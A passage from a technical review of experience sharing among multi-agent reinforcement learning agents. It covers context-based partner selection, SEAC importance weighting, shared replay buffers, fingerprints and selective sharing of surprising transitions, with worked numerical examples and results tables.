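where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, which records how much each one varies and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation and then takes the ordinary straight-line distance. The units of measurement therefore do not matter.

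For a small example, take three agents in a network that passes tasks around, and two features. One is the agent's own load divided by its neighbours' average load, and the other is the number of tasks its neighbours receive per step. With K = 4, agent 1 might report relative loads of 0.7, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.9, which average 1.0. The full summaries are:

| Agent | Relative load | Neighbours' tasks per step |
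|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Let the standard deviations be 0.4 and 0.1. Agents 1 and 2 differ by half a standard deviation in load and not at all in the other feature, so their distance is 0.5. Agents 1 and 3 differ by 1.5 and 2 standard deviations, so their distance is √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. The distance between agents 2 and 3 is √(1² + 2²) = 2.24.

If the two features had a correlation of 0.8, the distance between agents 1 and 3 would fall to 2.0, because their features differ in the same direction, as the correlation predicts. The distance between agents 1 and 2 would rise to 0.83, because only one feature differs.

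### A missing minus sign

Suppose all three agents are in the same cluster. The supervisor now needs a probability for each possible transfer, and Garant and colleagues define it as

P(h, j) = exp(d(h, j)) / Σ exp(d(a, b))

where the sum runs over all pairs in the cluster. This formula gives a higher probability to agents that are further apart. The surrounding text has the opposite aim, that agents under similar dynamics should be more likely to share. A minus sign before the distance would fix it. The table gives the probability of a transfer in each direction, leaving out pairs of an agent with itself.

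| Pair | Distance | With exp(distance), as printed | With exp(−distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 3.6% | 38.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 2.50 | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| 2 and 3 | 2.24 | 20.2% | 6.7% |

With the formula as printed, agent 1 is about seven times as likely to get data from agent 3 as from agent 2, but adding the minus sign reverses those odds.

The 2014 version has the same error. The short version that Garant and colleagues published at a conference in 2017 puts a kernel in the exponent instead. A kernel is a score that is higher for more similar agents, so that formula does what the text describes. The mistake is probably in the notation, because the full 2017 paper calls the table of distances a Gram matrix, which normally means a table of similarities. Clustering would also limit the error's effect, since only agents in the same cluster can share.

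Even with the sign changed, the supervisor arranges on average at most one transfer per cluster in each interval, because the probabilities in a cluster add up to 1. If 100 agents formed five clusters, the average agent would receive at most 5% more data than it collected itself, which seems far too little to explain the gains in the experiments. The 2014 version has an extra parameter T, which appears to give every pair T chances of being drawn. With T = 5 and the minus sign, agent 1 would receive agent 2's data 91% of the time and agent 3's 23% of the time. The experiments probably used something closer to this rule.

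The probabilities also depend only on relative distances, so in a cluster of two agents, each transfer has a probability of 50% however different the agents are. Garant and colleagues expect an agent unlike all the others to end up without partners, but the formula alone does not ensure this.

### The task-allocation experiments

In the experiments, agents form a square lattice in which each interacts with four neighbours. New tasks enter an agent's routing queue. The agent either works on a task itself or forwards it to a neighbour, which then has the same choice. A task needs 10 steps of work on average. Its service time is the time from its creation to its completion. For each decision, the agent receives a reward of 1/d, where d is the estimated service time of the agent that gets the task. The reward is 0.04 if the estimate is 25 steps and 0.01 if it is 100.

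The context summary consists of nine numbers: the agent's relative load, the rate at which each of the four neighbours receives tasks from outside the network, and the rate at which each receives them from other agents. These features suit the reward because a neighbour that receives many tasks is likely to be slow.

The main comparison used 100 agents and runs of 10,000 steps. Tasks arose either at the edge of the lattice, where agents had to learn to pass them inwards, or in the centre, where they had to learn to pass them outwards. Garant and colleagues tried 11 arrival rates. Below this range even random policies did well, and above it the queues would have grown without limit even under the best policy. They ran each combination of task location and arrival rate five times each with zero, one, four and nine supervisors, for a total of 440 runs.

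With tasks at the edge and one supervisor, service time rose to about 100 steps per task as poor policies filled the queues, then settled at about 25. Garant and colleagues measured the whole course of learning by the area between the service-time curve and the lowest service time that any configuration reached. A network that spends 2,000 steps at 50 steps above that minimum accumulates an area of 100,000, and halving that time halves the area.

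Compared with no sharing, sharing cut this area nearly in half with one supervisor and by more than 25% with nine. A single supervisor can match any two of its 99 subordinates, while each of the nine oversees only about ten agents, all from the same part of the lattice.

Larger networks gained more. With nine supervisors, the improvement was roughly 30% for 100 agents, and the median improvement was about 40% for 729. Garant and colleagues attribute this to the more diverse pool of agents in a larger system. The number of agents per supervisor may matter more than the size of the network, because each supervisor in the 729-agent network had about 80 subordinates instead of ten. Consistent with this, the 40% gain falls between the results for supervisors with ten subordinates and with 99. The 2014 version mentions only 30 simulations across the three network sizes (100, 324 and 729 agents),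 so these figures are less certain than those of the main comparison.

The sharing agents learned from more data per time step than the independent ones, as in Tan's hunting experiments. The main comparison therefore cannot show whether choosing partners by context mattered or whether any extra data would have helped as much.

### Communication and the reporting interval

A single supervisor can relay each agent's data to 98 others, while each of nine supervisors can relay it to only about a ninth as many. Consistent with this, Garant and colleagues found that nine supervisors needed about a ninth as much communication as one. Computation falls further because the time to choose partners grows with the cube of the number of subordinates. Nine supervisors with ten subordinates each together need about a hundredth of the computation of one supervisor with 99.

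Communication averaged 43 bytes per step for each subordinate, or about 5 kilobytes per report. The 2017 paper reports this figure for lossless compression, which preserves the data exactly, but the 2014 version says messages can reach this size with lossy compression. The per-step average did not depend on K. Garant and colleagues take this as a sign that their algorithm picks out useful opportunities, but it would happen anyway if the number of partners stayed the same, since doubling K doubles the size of each report and halves the number of reports.

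Lossy compression replaces the sequence of states and rewards with a smooth curve fitted to a sample of the points. Sampling every fifteenth step had a negligible effect on learning and, according to the 2017 paper, cut communication to a fifth. Sampling less often saved little more, because the agents still had to send every action exactly. The method works here because loads and rewards change gradually. It would work less well for a robot whose reward jumps from 0 to 1 when it reaches a doorway.

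In most experiments K was 115, a compromise between performance and communication. Garant and colleagues tested eight values of K in a 100-agent network with one supervisor, with ten runs for each value, and performance declined as K grew. A long report can mix data from different conditions, as robot A's stored transitions did after its neighbour changed its behaviour. A very short report is noisier because it averages fewer observations.

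### Noise in the features

In the most informative experiment, Garant and colleagues tested what happens when supervisors choose partners badly by adding random noise to the context features before groups were formed. At noise level 1, the noise had a standard deviation at least as large as that of any feature, which in their view effectively removed the information.

At that level, the mean area under the learning curve was about the same as without sharing, but the results varied widely. Sharing was as likely to halve the area as to double it. The possible harm is larger than the possible benefit, because an area of 100 would fall to 50 in the good case and rise to 200 in the bad one. Someone who runs the network only once cannot know in advance which will happen.

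This result fills part of the gap in the main comparison. On average, agents with noisy features did not benefit from the extra data they received, so the gains in the main comparison must have depended on choosing suitable partners.

Garant and colleagues describe the method as robust to poor features, and the 2014 version explains that the method finds opportunities to share only when contexts are close. The wide variation contradicts this explanation. If supervisors had stopped sharing when the features became useless, the results would have matched those of independent agents. The formulas suggest why sharing continued. Mahalanobis distance is relative to the spread of the data, so noise that increases the spread leaves typical distances about the same. With nine features, the squared distance between two randomly chosen summaries averages about 18, whether the features contain information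 or only noise. The sampling probabilities are also relative, so the supervisor cannot tell from them when all the possible partners are unsuitable.

The features may still have been somewhat useful. When the added noise is as large as a feature's standard deviation, the noisy feature still has a correlation of 0.71 with its true value, although the same noise lowers the correlation more for features that vary less. In the 2014 version, the average benefit had disappeared by noise level 0.75, where the most variable feature would keep a correlation of 0.8. How quickly the benefit fades matters to anyone who has to guess which features to use.

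### What the agents still need in common

The agents must be homogeneous and have the same number of neighbours, because otherwise their summaries have different lengths and their actions do not correspond. Sharing between agents with different actions would require an inter-task mapping, which Garant and colleagues do not address.

The method as described compares neighbours in a fixed order, so it treats two agents as different even if their situations would be identical after rotating one agent's directions. Suppose agent 1's northern neighbour receives 0.3 tasks per step and its other neighbours none, while agent 2's busy neighbour is the eastern one. Keeping these agents separate stops agent 2 from wrongly learning from agent 1 that forwarding north is slow. But it also stops them from sharing experience that would be valid if the directions were rotated to match. In a symmetric lattice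 with tasks at the edge, many agents have such counterparts on other sides.

The designer also has to choose good features. The 2014 version proposes checking them with a measure called context feature fidelity. The designer estimates the agents' transition and reward models offline, measures how much each pair of models differs, and calculates the correlation between these differences and the distances between context features. A fidelity near 1 means that agents with similar features have similar dynamics. The check requires the full models that the features are meant to replace, and it tries every way of matching one agent's partners to another's, which is 3.6 million ways for ten partners. Garant and colleagues do not report the fidelity of the features in their experiments.

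One of those features, an agent's relative load, is questionable because it depends on the agent's own policy as well as its surroundings. An agent that accepts every task has a higher load than one that forwards most of them. The feature could therefore separate two agents that face the same local dynamics but behave differently, which is also one of the objections to comparing policies.

Finally, interactions must be sparse, and each agent's dynamics must stay about the same for K steps. Even then, agents in the same context may need to act differently. If two similar agents both learn that a shared neighbour is idle, both may forward their tasks to it and overload it, much as Berenji and Vengerov's agents competed for the same opportunities. Regrouping can detect the overload only after it has happened.

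### Supervisors and strength of interaction

The idea of supervisors came from earlier work by two of the same researchers. In *Self-Organization for Coordinating Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Lesser and Abdallah (2010) placed agents that interact strongly under one supervisor, which coordinated how they explored. The agents do not need to be alike for this. Garant and colleagues use similar groups to share experience, which limits which agents can share. In the 2014 version's example of a worldwide network of servers, Sydney and Oregon may face very similar conditions, but they will never exchange data if they report to different regional supervisors.

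*Selective Experience Sharing in Reinforcement Learning Enhances Interference Management* (2025) also uses interaction between agents to decide which experience to share. A mobile-phone base station adds another station's transitions to its replay memory if the interference between their cells meets certain conditions. Strong interference means that two stations affect each other, but their local dynamics may still differ.

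### Learning the groups

Few researchers have built directly on context-based sharing. Scopus, a citation database, lists two citations of the short version of the paper by Garant and colleagues. Several later methods learn which agents to group, but most share neural-network parameters rather than transitions.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to comparing local dynamics without hand-made features. Before training, the agents act at random, and a neural network learns to predict each agent's next observation and reward from its current observation and action. The network also receives a short code for each agent, which is the only input that identifies the agent. Agents with similar dynamics and rewards therefore tend to get similar codes. The method groups the codes by k-means and trains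 one policy network per group.

The groups matched the agents' true types in every environment tested, even where agents could not observe their own type. In a simulated warehouse, 16 robots of two types earned rewards only for delivering shelves of their own colour. The table shows the highest average returns.

| Networks | Return |
|---|---|
| One per robot | 0.33 |
| One for all robots | 1.03 |
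| One for all robots, with each robot's number as an input | 21.30 |
| One per learned group | 32.27 |

Rewards in the warehouse were rare, so robots with separate networks had little to learn from. In a simpler task with frequent rewards, separate networks did almost as well as learned groups. Grouping also made it possible to train 200 agents of four types, which would have required too much computation with separate networks.

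Christianos and colleagues fix the groups before training, so the groups cannot change if the agents' dynamics diverge later. The initial data also come from partners that act at random. Christianos and colleagues also acknowledge that agents with identical dynamics and rewards may still need different roles.

Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, regroup agents during training. They also learn a prediction model, but use it to calculate a distance between each pair of agents. At intervals, they form new groups from these distances. When the groups change, a matching step assigns each new group an existing policy to inherit.

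The method was tested in battles from the video game StarCraft. In easy battles, the distances often did not follow unit type. In harder battles they did, but even units of the same type drifted into different roles. Similar abilities at the start are therefore not a reliable guide to which agents should share later.

In another set of tasks, changing the regrouping interval from 20 to 2,000 updates made almost no difference. Each agent in those tasks had a fixed colour and had to reach a landmark of the same colour, so there was little change for regrouping to track. This may explain why long intervals did not cause the harm that Garant and colleagues saw from long reporting intervals. The method also trained at 71% of the speed of a single shared network. The number of pairwise distances grows with the square of the number of agents, reaching 265,356 for a lattice of 729 agents. Regional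 supervisors avoid this kind of computation.

Other methods group agents by behaviour. In *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), each agent infers a role from its current observations, and a shared network turns the role into a policy. Training encourages any two agents to have either similar roles or clearly different behaviour. An agent can change roles during a battle, for example when it is injured. Agents can therefore start out alike and then specialise, but similar behaviour does not guarantee similar local dynamics, as Garant and colleagues had argued.

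Two methods regroup agents during learning to improve coordination. *HYGMA* (2025) clusters agents by the history of their states, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (2025) splits and merges groups that share parts of a neural network.

The problem of finding partners also arises when agents do not interact. In *CAESAR* (2024), each agent works on its own copy of one of several tasks, and nobody knows which agents have the same task. One task might give a reward of −1 for the first action and +1 for the second, while another gives the reverse. If equal numbers of agents had each task, averaging all their Q-tables would give 0 for both actions, so a server selects which tables to average for each agent.

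## Actor-critic agents that learn from one another's transitions

Most methods that learn which agents to group then train one neural network per group, but agents can also keep separate networks and train them all on the same experience. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) introduced SEAC, in which each agent updates its actor and critic from its own latest steps and those of every other agent. SEAC's agents act in one shared environment and each learns its own policy, whereas A3C's workers all improve a single policy in separate copies of a task. SEAC requires all agents to have the same observation and action spaces.

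### Two losses and a weight

Suppose agent k observes o_k, takes action a_k, receives reward r_k and then observes o_k′. Agent i evaluates this step with its own critic V_i, which gives a TD error of

δ_i(k) = r_k + γ V_i(o_k′) − V_i(o_k)

Agent i trains its actor π_i and its critic by minimising two losses:

L_actor = −δ_i(i) · log π_i(a_i | o_i) − λ Σ_k≠i w_ik · δ_i(k) · log π_i(a_k | o_k)

L_critic = δ_i(i)² + λ Σ_k≠i w_ik · δ_i(k)²

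The first term of each loss is the ordinary actor-critic loss on agent i's own step, and the sum adds terms for the other agents' steps, weighted by the constant λ. When λ is 0, the agents learn independently. Christianos and colleagues set λ to 1 and found that performance changed little over a wide range of values.

The importance weight w_ik is the chance that agent i would have taken the action, divided by the chance that agent k took it:

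w_ik = π_i(a_k | o_k) / π_k(a_k | o_k)

Actor-critic learning needs this weight because it is on-policy, meaning its updates assume that the learner's own policy chose the actions. Suppose that at one spot, robot k goes forward half the time and turns the other half, while the learner goes forward 10% of the time and turns 90%. A forward step by k has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a turn has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If k passes the spot 100 times, its 50 forward steps count as 10 and its 50 turns count as 90, the same mix the learner would have produced.

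If one of those forward steps earns a reward of 0, and the learner values the old position at 0.4 and the new one at 0.6, then with γ = 0.9 the TD error is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14. The weight reduces this to 0.028, so the learner becomes only slightly more likely to go forward.

The weight does not adjust for how often each agent visits a state. This helps exploration, because a learner that has never reached the far end of a warehouse still receives transitions from a robot that has.

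The weight above covers a single step, but the experiments used five-step returns. A full correction would multiply the ratios for all five actions, so if each ratio were between 0.5 and 1.5, the product could range from about 0.03 to 7.6.

### What the weight leaves uncorrected

The weight compares how likely two agents were to choose an action. It does not depend on what happened after the action, so it cannot correct for a difference in local dynamics.

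Take robots A and B at their separate doorways, where entering succeeds 90% of the time for A and 20% for B, and the detour is worth 0.6. In 100 passes each, suppose A enters 80 times, with 72 successes, and B enters 40 times, with 8 successes. When A learns from B, each of B's entries has a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2, so they count as 80 entries with 16 successes. A's estimate for entering is then

(72 + 16)/(80 + 80) = 0.55

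B weights each of A's entries by 0.5 and also estimates 0.55. Both robots take the detour, and A loses 0.3 on every pass, as it did when the robots pooled their data in equal parts. Without weights, the estimate would have been 80/120 = 0.67, and B would have lost instead of A.

Christianos and colleagues derive their losses for two agents that see the whole state, including which doorway each is at. They also assume symmetry, meaning that if the agents swap places and actions, their rewards and next states swap too. The derivation does not cover robots that record only "at the doorway", because that record leaves out the neighbour.

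The derivation also assumes that an agent's reward depends only on its own action. Two robots that share a doorway violate this assumption. As before, let A enter on 80% of passes and B on 10%, where an entry succeeds whenever the other robot takes the detour. In 100 passes, B enters 10 times and succeeds twice. SEAC's weight of 0.8/0.1 = 8 makes these count as 80 entries with 16 successes, which is still a 20% success rate, although A's own entries succeed 90% of the time.

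A complete weight would also include the partner's action. When B enters, its partner A takes the detour 20% of the time, but when A enters, its partner B takes it 90% of the time. Each success is therefore multiplied by a further 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each failure by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. B's 2 successes now count as 72 and its 8 failures as 8, which matches A's own record exactly. The corrected estimate is right on average but very noisy, because those two successes make up 90% of the total weight.

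The complete weight also requires every agent's policy, but an agent that learns on its own has only its own ratio. In *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (2025), agents repeatedly average the logarithms of their ratios with their neighbours' until all of them can recover the joint ratio.

Leaving out the partner's factor causes little error while the agents behave alike. In a symmetric game, that factor compares the same two policies as SEAC's weight, so both are near 1 when the policies are similar. In SEAC's experiments, most weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5. The error grows as agents specialise, which the robots at a shared doorway have to do. The weights don't measure differences that lie outside the agents, as with the neighbours at separate doorways.

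*Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar weight to language models that learn from one another's answers. It corrects for answer length by using, in effect, the average ratio per token. If the learner makes each of 100 tokens 0.9 times as likely as the sender did, the ratio for the whole answer is about 0.00003, while the per-token average is 0.9. A second adjustment favours answers from models that resemble the learner. If a checker scores each answer by itself, an answer gets the same reward whichever model wrote it, so the main thing to correct is the difference between policies.

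### Experiments with rare rewards

Christianos and colleagues tested SEAC in four kinds of task in which agents seldom receive a reward:

- In the pursuit task, at least two of three predators must be next to the prey at the same time.
- In a StarCraft battle, three marines receive 1 for a win or −1 for a defeat, and nothing before the end.
- In level-based foraging, agents and food items have levels. Agents can collect an item only if the levels of those loading it add up to at least the item's level.
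- In the robot warehouse, each robot sees the 3 by 3 cells around it and earns 1 for delivering a requested shelf. It must then find an empty place for that shelf before it can fetch another.

The main baselines were agents that learned only from their own data and agents that shared one network trained on all their data. Christianos and colleagues also tested QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into a value for the team, and MADDPG, which trains each agent with a critic that takes all agents' observations and actions as input. The table shows mean returns over five runs. The return is the share of food collected in the foraging tasks and the number of deliveries in 500 steps in the warehouse tasks.

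| Task | Own data only | One network | SEAC | QMIX | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 2.04 |
| StarCraft, 3 marines | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Foraging, 15 by 15, 3 agents | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cooperative foraging, 8 by 8, 2 agents | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Warehouse, 10 by 11, 4 robots | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
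| Warehouse, 10 by 20, 4 robots | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEAC did better than both main baselines in every task, but its StarCraft score shows only that the marines had learned to run away. SEAC's lead over independent learners is about ten standard errors in the larger warehouse and less than two in the smaller one. Sharing experience increased computing time by between 0.4% and 3.9%.

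In the warehouse, SEAC's returns began to rise after roughly 1/N as many steps as those of N independent agents, as expected with N times as much data per step. The single network used the same amount of data and learned about as quickly, but its returns levelled off lower, so extra data alone does not explain SEAC's final scores. Christianos and colleagues suggest that agents with slightly different policies coordinate better. They also found that independent agents learned at different rates. A robot that gets ahead can make all the deliveries itself, leaving the others without rewards to learn from.

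A single network may be able to perform better than it did in this comparison. The network gave every robot the same policy, and Christianos and colleagues had tuned the settings for independent learners in the warehouse. In the later warehouse experiment with coloured shelves, a single network did far better once it received each robot's number as an input.

The pursuit and foraging tasks violate the assumption that an agent's reward depends only on its own action, since a lone predator earns nothing no matter how well it moves. SEAC still improved on independent learning in both tasks. The agents needed similar skills and their policies stayed similar, so their local dynamics were probably close enough for shared experience to help.

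### Newer results in the same tasks

Newer methods have solved the cooperative foraging task. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024), three methods reached a perfect score of 1.000, compared with SEAC's 0.64. One was MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and the other two treat the agents as a sequence. In a warehouse with two robots, the best of the three scored 17.79. MAPPO had already scored 17.48 in a task with the same name in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020).

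The two warehouse scores come from different versions of the simulator. According to *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the newer version ends an episode as soon as two robots collide, while the original resolves the conflict and continues. MAPPO scored 38.74 and 13.78 in the benchmark's two four-robot warehouses, below SEAC's 45.11 and 23.96. Comparisons with SEAC are also uncertain because Christianos and colleagues evaluated the best saved version from each run.

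SEAC's lead over QMIX in the warehouse is also weak evidence of how well QMIX can perform. In a small project, *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025), QMIX did 8.5 times as well as independent learners in a warehouse task after extensive tuning and long exploration.

Researchers have moved on to harder versions of these tasks, as *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) did for both foraging and the warehouse. The hard warehouse tasks have half as many requested shelves as robots. *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025) reports that its method, SMPE², performed best on three of them. A competing method that encourages agents to behave differently from one another did well on two of the three but failed completely on the third, which had four robots in the larger warehouse.

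The ranking depends on the conditions. *Cooperating with Future Collaborators* (October 2026) tested four warehouse agents that are not all active at the same time. When their active periods did not overlap, SMPE² completed 66% of tasks, ordinary MAPPO 71%, and MAPPO trained with SPL, the paper's own method, 87%.

Total return also doesn't show how a team achieves it. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, found that policies with nearly the same return could coordinate in very different ways. For the warehouse, they count cancelled movements, which occur when robots get in each other's way. Measuring how agents divide the work could test the explanation that independent robots do badly because one of them takes all the deliveries.

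### One common replay buffer

Q-learning agents can share transitions without importance weights because Q-learning is off-policy. In the simplest design, all agents put their transitions into one replay buffer, and each agent trains its own network on samples from that buffer. Sharing still requires the agents' local dynamics to match.

Christianos and colleagues tried a close equivalent, in which every training batch contained equal numbers of transitions from each agent's buffer. In a warehouse task, this made returns more consistent between runs but hardly changed the average. In a foraging task, the average return rose significantly and, at its best, exceeded SEAC's. The batches were the same size with and without sharing, so the gain in foraging came from more varied data rather than more data per update.

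*Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2024) reports no significant benefit from a common buffer in two other tasks, Pursuit and Battle. In longer Pursuit runs, agents with a common buffer ended up slightly worse than agents that shared nothing. Agents did better when they shared only selected transitions.

They also tested SEAC in Pursuit. After 800,000 steps it performed much worse than Q-learning agents that shared nothing, and it needed about 8 million steps to catch up. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing, because SEAC uses each transition once while the Q-learning agents replay theirs many times.

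A common buffer can also be combined with rewards for exploring. Hernandez, Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL*, did this in a task where several pursuers chase an evader, and all of them receive a reward when one catches it. Each pursuer had its own Q-network. In the main variant it also received a novelty bonus, which was larger the less a new state resembled those it had already seen in the episode. The total reward was

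r = r_task + 0.1 × r_novelty

Hernandez and colleagues tested each of four variants with separate buffers and with a common one, in 15 runs of 200,000 steps. Novelty rewards helped in both settings, and combining them with a common buffer gave the best results. The common buffer also helped ordinary Q-learning agents, but less.

In another variant, a state stopped being novel for everyone once k pursuers had visited it. With k = 1 the pursuers learned faster at first, but those with individual novelty rewards overtook them. Larger values of k did worse. Giving the pursuers different weights for novelty did not help either.

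This is preliminary evidence from one task, reported as learning curves. Sharing rewards may also be a problem, because a novelty bonus depends on what the sender had seen earlier in the episode. The receiver could have earned a different bonus for the same transition, even with identical dynamics.

*Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (Bapoo and Nyirenda, July 2026) compared three actor-critic methods whose agents share a buffer. Each agent had its own networks and chose both a type of action and a number for it, such as its strength or direction. Bapoo and Nyirenda tested groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents in two tasks, with ten runs of 5,000 episodes each. The table shows average returns in the Goal task, where higher (less negative) is better.

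| Method | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Actor-Critic | −8.551 | −7.914 | −7.885 | −7.893 |
| Soft Actor-Critic | −8.200 | −8.239 | −8.268 | −8.188 |
| Truncated Quantile Critics | −8.155 | −8.225 | −8.109 | −8.120 |

Only Greedy Actor-Critic clearly benefited. In the other task, Platform, its return rose from 0.170 with one agent to 0.183 with three and 0.185 with five or ten. Training time rose from 41 minutes with one agent to six hours with ten. Bapoo and Nyirenda tested for significant differences only among the multi-agent versions. But if the single-agent runs varied about as much as the multi-agent ones, Greedy Actor-Critic's gain in Goal is far too large to be chance, while the changes in the other two methods could be.

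The gain more likely came from better actions, produced by combining several policies, than from shared experience. The program combined all the agents' choices into one action, applied it to the task and stored the resulting transition. Ten agents therefore collected no more experience than one, and they all saw the same transitions. The agents also did not interact as separate players in a Markov game.

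### Old transitions from learning partners

A replay buffer also keeps transitions from times when the other agents behaved differently, which is why robot A kept overvaluing its doorway after its neighbour's behaviour changed. Some researchers avoided this problem by using a short buffer of recent transitions, or no buffer. Foerster and colleagues objected that this wastes data and can make training unstable, and they tested two ways to keep old transitions usable.

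The first is an importance weight for the partners. The agent stores the probability with which the other agents chose their actions b, and when it replays the transition, it weights the squared TD error by

w = π_others, now(b | s) / π_others, then(b | s)

This weight corrects for changes in the other agents' policies, whereas SEAC's corrects for the policy of the agent that acted. Suppose robot A's neighbour used to give way 90% of the time and now does so 50% of the time. An old success then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and an old failure 0.5/0.1 = 5. A hundred old entries, with 90 successes and 10 failures, count as 50 of each, which gives the correct value of 0.5.

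Such weights can become very large, so Foerster and colleagues limited them to between 0.01 and 2. In the example, the failures would then count as only 20, so the estimate would be 50/70 = 0.71 and the robot would still prefer entering to the detour. Limiting the weights makes the estimate less noisy but brings back part of the bias. If agents see only part of the state, even the full weights are approximate.

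The second way is to mark each transition with a fingerprint, a small amount of information about when the agent collected it. Foerster and colleagues added the training iteration and the rate of random exploration to each observation. The network can then learn one value for a doorway early in training and another later, without a full description of its partners' policies.

In the tests, three or five StarCraft marines fought an equal team controlled by the game. Each marine was a separate agent that saw only its surroundings. Training lasted 2,500 episodes, and the exploration rate fell from 100% to 2% over the first 1,500. Agents without replay did badly. Those with ordinary replay did better in every test, even though the replay mixed old and new data.

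For networks without memory, fingerprints improved results greatly, while importance weights helped only slightly. As exploration declined, most weights became very small, leaving only a few transitions with much influence. Combining the two methods brought no further gain. Networks with memory benefited less, because they could often tell from the marines' apparently random movements that data came from early in training.

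### One network for all agents

Agents that share one network learn from every agent's data and need no importance weights between their current policies. Whether this works depends on how much their roles differ. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests, a shared network did poorly in Pursuit, where agents must approach a target from different sides, but in Adversarial-Pursuit, where the learners were the prey, it did better than every method with separate networks.

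An agent's partners still change when they all share a network. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) studied "kernel drift", the change in each agent's transition probabilities as the others learn. Despite the word "Independent" in the title, the agents shared one replay buffer and one Q-network, which took each agent's number as an input. They had to reach a single goal on grids of 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 cells. Yamaguchi tested 19 combinations of grid size and crowding, with 50 runs each.

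All the agents reached the goal reliably only on small, uncrowded grids. Yamaguchi attributes the failures just outside these conditions to drift, and those in the most crowded conditions mainly to noisy gradients. The study measured drift indirectly, by how much TD errors varied. Removing the agents' numbers made this variation low and steady, which Yamaguchi takes as proof that drift had disappeared. But agents with identical policies can still all change at once, which would change each one's local dynamics.

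Outdated data is also an unlikely explanation for trouble in the largest groups. The buffer held 100,000 transitions. If every agent adds one per step, 256 agents replace its contents in about 390 steps, which is less than two full-length episodes, while two agents would take 50,000 steps.

In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026), Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30 by 30 grid, where each repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators receive 1 each and two defectors receive 0. If only one defects, the defector receives 1 + D and the cooperator −D. Defecting therefore always yields D more in the current round. The agents observed only their own and their neighbours' last actions, and shared one Q-network and one buffer.

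Weng and Lee varied D and the amount of exploration during training, then measured cooperation over 5,000 steps without learning, in 30 runs per setting. Cooperation declined steadily as either increased. Training remained stable, but the average gap between the Q-values of the two actions shrank towards zero. At D = 0.25, the gap would have been 0.25 if agents had learned that defection brings a higher reward and their actions had no effect on their neighbours' later behaviour. The small gap therefore supports Weng and Lee's view that the shared network could no longer tell the two actions apart.

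Weng and Lee then divided the agents at random into ten groups and gave each group its own network. Cooperation became less sensitive to heavy exploration, but it was much lower to begin with. They counted cooperation as having collapsed when it fell below 55% with one network and below 15% with ten.

Adding information about training to the network's inputs worked better. With both the current exploration temperature and the progress of training as inputs, cooperation held steady as exploration increased. Either input alone helped only at some levels of exploration. These inputs resemble Foerster and colleagues' fingerprints, but they can hardly have worked by marking old data. The buffer held 90,000 transitions, which covers only the last 100 steps of 900 agents, and neither input changes noticeably over 100 steps of a 95,000-step training period.

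## Sharing only selected experience

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that their deep Q-learning agents gained no significant benefit from a common replay buffer, but did much better when each agent shared only its most surprising transitions. Other methods select experience by how uncertain the agents are, how strongly they affect one another, or whether the receiver has failed at a task.

### Broadcasting surprises

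Gerstgrasser and colleagues' method, SUPER, adds one step to ordinary deep Q-learning. After the agents store their new transitions in their own replay buffers, each agent copies a selected few of its transitions into all the others' buffers. Each agent then trains its own network on samples from its buffer.

An agent selects transitions by the absolute value of their TD errors. Suppose a pursuer values a move at 0.4 and the position it leads to at 0.6, with γ = 0.9. An ordinary step gives a reward of −0.1, so its TD error is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.04. If the same move also completes a capture, which adds 5 to the reward, the error is 5.04. Prioritized replay uses the same measure to decide which transitions a single agent replays more often.

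Each agent keeps the TD errors of its last 1,500 transitions and aims to share a fixed fraction β of its experience, 10% in the main experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tried three rules:

- The quantile rule shares a transition if its error is among the largest in the list. With β = 10%, it has to be at least as large as the 150th largest.
- The Gaussian rule calculates a threshold from the mean and variance of the errors, as if they followed a normal distribution. An agent can update these two numbers without storing the list.
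- The stochastic rule shares each transition with a probability that grows with its error.

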